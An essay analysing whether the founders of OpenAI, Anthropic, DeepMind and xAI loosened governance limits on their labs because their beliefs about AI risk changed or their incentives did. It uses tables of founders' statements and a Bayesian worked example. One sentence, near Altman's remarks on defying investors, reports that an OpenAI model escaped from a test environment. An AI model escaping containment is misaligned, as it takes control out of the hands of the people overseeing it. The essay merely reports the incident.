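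But OpenAI could have prevented such a mistake with a much smaller change, by requiring the board to hear the chief executive's answer and take independent advice before dismissing him. By December 2024 it had already replaced most of the directors involved. Ending the nonprofit's control would have gone much further, and it would have benefited Altman in particular, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed him. The danger was also easy to foresee. A board with the power to fire a chief executive may use it badly, and Altman had publicly described that power as a safeguard.

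### "Growth serves the mission"

Altman also argued that OpenAI's founders had misunderstood what AGI would be like. He wrote that many people around the early company thought a few trusted people should control it. He now favoured "democratic AI", which meant giving everyone powerful tools. He also said OpenAI could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted. On this view, money for computing power directly serves the mission. Taylor added in October 2025 that the nonprofit's stake would grow with the business, and its charitable work would grow as a result.

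This reason does well on foreseeability, because the founders began with no plan for products. Some evidence also supports it. By December 2024 more than 300 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them without paying. OpenAI said that selling its first product had taught it how much real-world safety differs from what it had expected in the lab. A small lab without customers would have helped fewer people, and it might have learned less about how people misuse AI.

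But OpenAI adopted its limits for cases where growth and the mission conflict. In 2019 it told investors and staff that the Charter came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". It now describes its structure as "ensuring the company's mission and commercial success advance together". The two may advance together most of the time, since useful products help people and earn money, but that doesn't help OpenAI decide what to do with a model that is both very profitable and dangerous.

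A richer charity does not solve that problem either. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy head, objected in December 2024 that the mission also depends on product decisions, such as prices and safety measures (The Decoder). A nonprofit that only gives grants has no say in those decisions. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testified in 2026 that he could not name any grants or research by OpenAI's nonprofit. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest commercial partner, though Nadella may not have followed the nonprofit closely.

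### "The rules should apply to everyone"

Hassabis never got the outside board he wanted from Google, and now proposes a standards body for all companies. Mallaby defends the decision to stay at Google. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepMind needed too much capital to remain independent, and that it had persuaded Google to put nearly a billion dollars a year into research in London. He also said that Hassabis disliked the chapter he wrote about DeepMind's attempts to leave.

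Mallaby's argument explains why DeepMind needed a rich owner, but not why it should do without outside overseers. Google could have paid for the research and still accepted an independent board. The argument for common rules is better, because a public regulator could stop dangerous projects at every lab, whereas a board at DeepMind could have stopped one while OpenAI or a Chinese lab carried on with something similar.

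DeepMind's founders had reason to know this by December 2015, when OpenAI became a competitor, yet they kept seeking a board for their own company for another five years. Common rules and company boards can also coexist. Banks have both regulators and independent directors, because a regulator cannot watch every decision and a company knows about its own problems first. Hassabis has since proposed a standards body as a substitute for the board he never got, which counts in favour of his explanation. But he did so five years after the talks with Google ended, and companies would at first be free to ignore its standards. His own position had also improved by then, since Google had put him in charge of all its most advanced AI.

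Anthropic makes a related argument about slowing down. Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. It expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research. A pause by one lab might do little except change which company builds the next model. Anthropic could still give its trustees the power to enforce a pause once named rivals had accepted the same terms. It would give up little if they never agreed, and it would not have to wait for a new law.

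### "Founders will protect the mission"

Anthropic arranged to give its founders a special voting share immediately before completing its public stock offering. Two people familiar with the plan said it would help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). The company did not comment at the time, but later cited its mission as the reason.

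Popular AI accepts that founder control could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns. Similar arrangements have not obviously hurt investors in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that, since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can probably demand the most control, so their extra votes may not have caused the difference.

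The founders could have foreseen that they would end up with few votes. The Next Web reported that they divided their holdings fairly evenly among seven people, and they knew they would have to keep selling shares to pay for computing power. Yet they received the power to decide almost every general vote, and the prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they usually cannot affect the result "regardless of how they vote". A veto over abandoning the company's public purpose, for example, would have been a much narrower way to protect the mission.

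The share gives the founders control but pays them nothing. The justification is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's case for its trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the trustees as independent and "financially disinterested" people who are supposed to help the company balance profit with its purpose. But the founders each own about 240 million shares, Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic can defend both choices only by arguing that the founders' knowledge and commitment make up for their financial interest.

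### No reason at all

Musk has not publicly explained why xAI dropped its public purpose in 2024. Needing capital would have been a poor reason, because Anthropic has raised billions as a public benefit corporation and OpenAI became one partly to attract investors. Musk controlled xAI, so the change gave him more freedom, and he is not known to have replaced that purpose with another limit.

Musk has held OpenAI to a much stricter standard. He testified in 2026 that he had meant his donations purely for a charitable purpose and that Altman had assured him OpenAI would not become a for-profit, although he admitted knowing about early discussions of such a change (Quartz (2026)). The best defence of the different standards is that xAI was a business from the start, so Musk did not divert charitable donations. But xAI's employees, customers and investors had also been entitled to rely on its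 stated purpose, and he could have told them when he dropped it.

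## Does loosening show changed beliefs or changed incentives?

A founder's stated reasons for loosening a limit cannot settle whether beliefs or incentives changed, because a founder who gave in to temptation would give much the same explanation as one who had learned from experience. It helps to work out what else we would expect to see under each motive, and to compare that with what the founders said and did at the time.

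### Five explanations and what they predict

Founders who loosen a limit on their company may now think AI is less dangerous, or they may fear it as much as ever but have more money or power to gain. Others may have watched the structure fail and decided that the design was wrong, or come to fear a rival's AI more than their own. Some may never have meant the limit to hold.

| Explanation | When the founder loosens the limit | What the founder says about risk | What replaces the limit | Who gains |
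|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk looks smaller | After reassuring evidence about AI | Warnings soften, in private too | Nothing | The founder need not gain |
| The temptation grew | When a large sum or a lot of power comes within reach | Warnings continue | Something the founder controls | The founder |
| The structure did not work | Soon after a visible failure | Warnings continue | A better guardian | The founder need not gain, and may lose power |
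| Rivals look more dangerous | After a rival catches up or gets ahead | Warnings continue, mostly about other labs | Rules that bind every lab | The company, which can compete more freely |
| The limit was never sincere | As soon as it costs the founder something | Warnings vary with the audience | Something that looks good | The founder |

When a company drops a limit on itself, a founder who gave in to temptation looks almost the same as one who never meant to keep the limit. But the first founder should have made some sacrifice to keep it before giving in. A founder who never took the charter's limits seriously could still have been terrified of AI.

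Temptation is just as hard to distinguish from fear of rivals, since a founder who wants to win has a motive to believe that rivals would be worse. The clearest test would come if rivals agreed to the same limit. A founder who feared only them should then accept it, while a tempted founder would probably find a reason to object to the terms.

### What the founders said as the limits changed

Founders can easily express fear of AI, but one who had stopped worrying might do so less often or more mildly. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier, Musk had signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months.

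For the other dates, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) quotes a remark Altman made at a conference six months before OpenAI's launch. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives Musk's and Amodei's estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Altman's most recent warnings appear in *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (Reuters, 2026) and *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

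| Founder and date | Statement about catastrophic risk | Main audience | Governance change at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015 | AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" | A technology conference | OpenAI starts as a nonprofit |
| Altman, May 2023 | Signs the statement on extinction | Governments and the public | The board dismisses him in November; the plan to end nonprofit control follows in December 2024 and the end of the cap in October 2025 |
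| Altman, September 2026 | Even a 10% risk of extinction is "unacceptable" | Readers of a business magazine | He puts off OpenAI's listing |
| Altman, 30 November 2026 | "We would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control | The public and other labs | OpenAI proposes shared safety standards |
| Amodei, July 2017 | AGI could destroy humanity, but this is a tail risk | Podcast listeners | Anthropic plans an outside committee in 2021 |
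| Amodei, May 2023 | Signs the statement on extinction | Governments and the public | The trust takes effect that year |
| Amodei, January 2026 | A long essay on the dangers ahead | General readers | The trust's directors become a majority in April, for about a month |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Investors, through lawyers | The founders arrange to receive 50.1% of general votes |
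| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | Labs must "slow down enough to navigate it safely" | Lawmakers | Anthropic delays training a model |
| Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, 2011 | AI is the "number 1 risk for this century" | An online forum | Google agrees to a safety board in 2014 |
| Hassabis, May 2023 | Signs the statement on extinction | Governments and the public | Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April |
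| Hassabis, July 2026 | Proposes a body that could coordinate a slowdown | The US government | He becomes DeepMind's chair in August |
| Musk, March 2023 | Signs the letter asking for a pause | AI labs and the public | He founds xAI as a benefit corporation the same month |
| Musk, undated | A 10–20% chance of doom | The public | xAI drops its public purpose in May 2024 |

None of the four founders in the table clearly softened their warnings as the limits loosened. Amodei's warnings grew stronger. In 2017 he called extinction a tail risk, but his later estimate of 10–25% is too high to be called that. Shontell writes that Musk's figure has "hovered" in its range, which does not suggest a large fall before he dropped xAI's public purpose.

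It is harder to tell whether Altman's beliefs changed. Reuters reported that when the interviewer asked him about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. The table has no statements from him between May 2023 and September 2026, and OpenAI made its two largest changes in that period. He may have worried less for a while and then become alarmed again. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he was writing that AI progress could go "very badly" in two ways.

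### Who was the audience?

The wording in Anthropic's prospectus is the least useful guide to what its founders believe. Investors can sue a company that omits a serious risk from its prospectus, so lawyers have good reason to list everything that might go wrong, but they also have to help sell the shares. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, published in September, a month before the filing, gave examples of possible wording, including a warning that the products might cause civilisation to collapse.

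Anthropic's real version was similar. In it, the company acknowledged that worry about existential risk exists even "within our organization" and warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" in the same document, discussing existential risk briefly and treating most failures to control AI as ordinary engineering problems.

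Both judgements are reasonable because they use different standards. The prospectus is alarming by the standards of a software company, but mild given that Anthropic's chief executive sees at least a 10% chance of doom. A founder who tailored warnings entirely to the audience might have dropped them for investors. Anthropic softened its warnings but kept them in the prospectus, although its lawyers might have insisted on them anyway.

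Amodei's legislative proposals had a different audience. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he listed five principles for a law:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- outside evaluators who work inside each lab;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people;
- control over the pace of the most advanced development.

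The last of these would let the government block a model that reached certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

The timing gives sceptics some support. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, whose leaders have joined calls for an AI law, take control of Congress in January. A founder with no fear of AI might also want to help write a law that seemed likely to pass, especially since Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company and could easily follow a rule requiring them. Scientific American reported similar suspicions about an earlier proposal to slow down, which Anthropic made days after filing confidentially to go public.

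But Amodei's position predates the election. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and thought even stronger regulation might become necessary. The proposals would also restrict Anthropic. But Congress may ignore them, which weakens them as evidence, because a founder gives up nothing by asking for a law that never passes. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside the company.

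Anthropic's delay is better evidence because it took effect immediately. The company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore reports that Amodei admitted this was much shorter than the 60 days he had called for. The announcement came 11 days after the share sale, too late to reduce the price investors had paid. But Anthropic's executives can end either wait at any time, as they could with its earlier delays.

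Altman told Shontell that he would have no problem defying his investors if he had to stop development. OpenAI did pause training in September after one of its models escaped from a test environment, though any lab might have done the same after such an embarrassing failure.

### How well the explanations fit each company

These scores are judgements, based on the timing, the warnings, the substitutes and the gains in each case.

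| Change | Smaller risk | Greater temptation | Failed structure | Dangerous rivals | Never sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 plan and the end of its cap | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Anthropic's founder share | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Hassabis's turn from a company board to common rules | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Poor |
| xAI's removal of its public purpose | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |

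Temptation best explains OpenAI's plan, which came when very large investments were within reach and would have freed Altman from the only body that could dismiss him. If he had only wanted better oversight after November 2023, he would probably have proposed it. The safety committee's new power to halt releases is some evidence for the failed-structure explanation.

Fear of rivals explains the end of the cap better than it explains the plan to end the nonprofit's control. But OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, weakens that explanation even for the cap. In it, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Founders who had loosened a limit because they feared their competitors would be less likely to welcome competition.

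It is fairly plausible that Altman was insincere about wanting limits on his control. The board first used its power against him in November 2023, when it fired him, and OpenAI proposed to end that power 13 months later. However, his years without equity are some evidence that he did not want the limits only for show.

**Anthropic.** None of the five explanations fits the founder share well. Anthropic said it was protecting its mission, which suggests it feared investors more than rivals. The trust also kept its right to choose most of the board. The company's refusal to slow down on its own is easier to explain. Amodei writes that Anthropic can pull the industry towards safer practices in what he calls a "Race to the Top", and that the leading company can do this best. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. He also rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian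 states to build AI first". A founder with these beliefs could become more worried about AI and still want fewer restrictions on his own company.

These beliefs are also very convenient for someone who runs the leading company. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the mission, and the decision to hold back Claude in 2022 supports his claim. A better test will come if Congress passes limits that apply to everyone and Anthropic has to choose between defending them and asking for exceptions.

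**DeepMind.** Google ended the talks, so we only need to explain why Hassabis lost interest in a board for one company. He probably learned something from seven years of failure. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's history, he had also hoped to bring the best AI developers together in a single team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project. A board at one company suited that plan, but it made less sense once OpenAI existed. His growing influence at Google may also have tempted him to drop the idea, but he asked for common rules in July 2026, before the public alarm of that autumn made such requests popular.

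Musk gave up a status that placed almost no burden on xAI, told hardly anyone and put nothing in its place, as one would expect if he had never taken the limit seriously. His fear of AI may still be real. In 2015, Slate Star Codex compared OpenAI's plan to sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb so that no country could monopolise it. The comparison was unkind but identified an assumption that the greatest danger was the wrong person controlling AI. A founder who believes this has little reason to limit himself. *Book review* describes it as strange that Musk, after often warning against a big corporation controlling AI, has merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate.

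### Updating twice

The earlier Bayesian example covered only whether a founder adopts a structure. In its middle case, 50% of worried founders and 20% of unworried ones adopt it. If there are 200 founders of each kind, 100 worried and 40 unworried founders adopt it, so an adopter has a 71% chance of being worried.

Suppose that 20 of those 100 worried founders later decide that AI is fairly safe. Of the 140 adopters, 80 are now worried and 60 are not. Then investors offer a great deal of money to companies without such limits. If 90% of the unworried founders loosen their limits, that is 54 founders, including 18 who used to worry. An observer's conclusion should depend on how many of the 80 worried founders also loosen theirs.

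| Worried founders who loosen under pressure | Founders who loosen in all | Chance that one of them was worried at adoption | Chance that one of them is still worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 42% | 13% |
| 40% | 86 | 58% | 37% |
| 70% | 110 | 67% | 51% |
| 90% | 126 | 71% | 57% |

Before the loosening, an adopter had a 57% chance of still being worried. In the first row, the loosening lowers that chance to 13%, which would justify the harshest criticism of the founders. In the last row, the chance stays at 57% because worried and unworried founders are equally likely to loosen the structure.

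All the inputs are invented, and the evidence does not show which row is right. If *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is right about the pressure from employees and suppliers, even a frightened founder will usually give in to it, and the lower rows are more realistic. The history of Ben & Jerry's also supports the lower rows. Critics who treat each loosening as an admission that the founder is not frightened are assuming something close to the first row.

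By the same figures, keeping a limit is evidence that a founder is worried. If 70% of the 80 worried founders loosen their limits, 24 keep them, as do 6 of the 60 unworried founders, so a founder who keeps a limit has an 80% chance of being worried. Anthropic's decision to leave the trust a majority of board seats through its listing is evidence of worry only to the extent that the trust restrains the founders.

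A founder's actions after loosening a limit can also change the estimate. In the third row, 56 of the 110 founders who loosen are still worried and 54 are not. If half of the worried founders then campaign for a law to bind every lab, and 15% of the others do, a campaigner has a 78% chance of being worried. But campaigning is good publicity when the public is frightened, and if that leads 40% of the unworried founders to campaign, the chance falls to 56%. OpenAI proposed its shared standards after months of public alarm, so its proposal is closer to the second case, where campaigning is weaker evidence of worry.

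### Why the inference is limited

The example treats each company as one person with one set of beliefs. In practice several people decide, and they may vote for the same change for different reasons. A board's decision to loosen a limit therefore shows what a majority would accept, not what any founder on that board would have done alone.

People who object to a change also tend to leave. Suppose six of a company's ten leaders are worried about AI, and three of those six resign over its direction. The share who are worried falls from 60% to 43%, although nobody has changed their mind. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Sutskever and Toner lost or gave up their board seats after the 2023 crisis. OpenAI's later decisions may therefore reflect a change in who was making them.

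Four companies are too few, and too closely connected, to support a statistical estimate. The same people were involved in several of them, including Musk, who had a part in three, and the founders watched one another's structures fail. A single new document could also reverse any of the scores above.

The timing of loosening does less to distinguish the five explanations than the table of predictions suggests, because all five predict more loosening as AI improves. Better models offer more profit, which increases temptation. They also make rivals more threatening and a weak guardian's mistakes more serious, and a limit adopted only for show starts to cost money. The most informative cases are those where one of these pressures was missing. xAI dropped its public purpose when keeping it would have cost little, so insincerity explains that case better than temptation does.

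Changed beliefs and changed incentives are also hard to separate within one person. A founder who stands to gain billions from a model may honestly find the arguments for its safety more convincing than before. Brockman and Sutskever admitted to something like this in 2017, when they said that thoughts of financial returns had kept them from challenging Musk over control. If money changed the belief, both explanations are true. An outsider would later hear the founder defend the decision sincerely, and even the founder might not know what had changed the belief.

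### Do structures reveal only bargaining power?

A sceptic could explain all of this by the founders' bargaining power, without reference to their beliefs. DeepMind's founders had sold their company, so Google could refuse the terms they wanted. OpenAI could impose caps on investors when there were few comparable companies to invest in, and removed them when investors had alternatives. Anthropic's founders received half the votes when investors were competing to buy the shares.

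Weiss, who stresses informal power over startups, gives this view some support. He argues that even guardians who share society's interests may give in if the company would otherwise fail. On this account, a charter and its later amendments reflect who had leverage when each was adopted.

This explanation accounts better for what founders got than for what they asked for. DeepMind's founders requested a company without shares, which would have made none of them richer. OpenAI's December 2024 plan also shows what the company asked for, though it is less flattering. A first proposal may be only an opening bid, but a founder still chooses which concessions to ask for.

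The founders' voluntary sacrifices are also hard to explain by leverage alone. Nobody forced Anthropic's founders to plan for outside directors in 2021 or to delay a model in November 2026, and Altman could probably have had equity in OpenAI if he had insisted early.

Bargaining power can even make a founder's choice more informative, because a founder who could have had almost any terms cannot blame the other side for the result. Musk controlled xAI, and he chose a weak limit and then removed it. Anthropic's founders were in a strong position in 2021, when they promised outsiders a growing share of the board, and again at the listing, when they kept the deciding votes for themselves.
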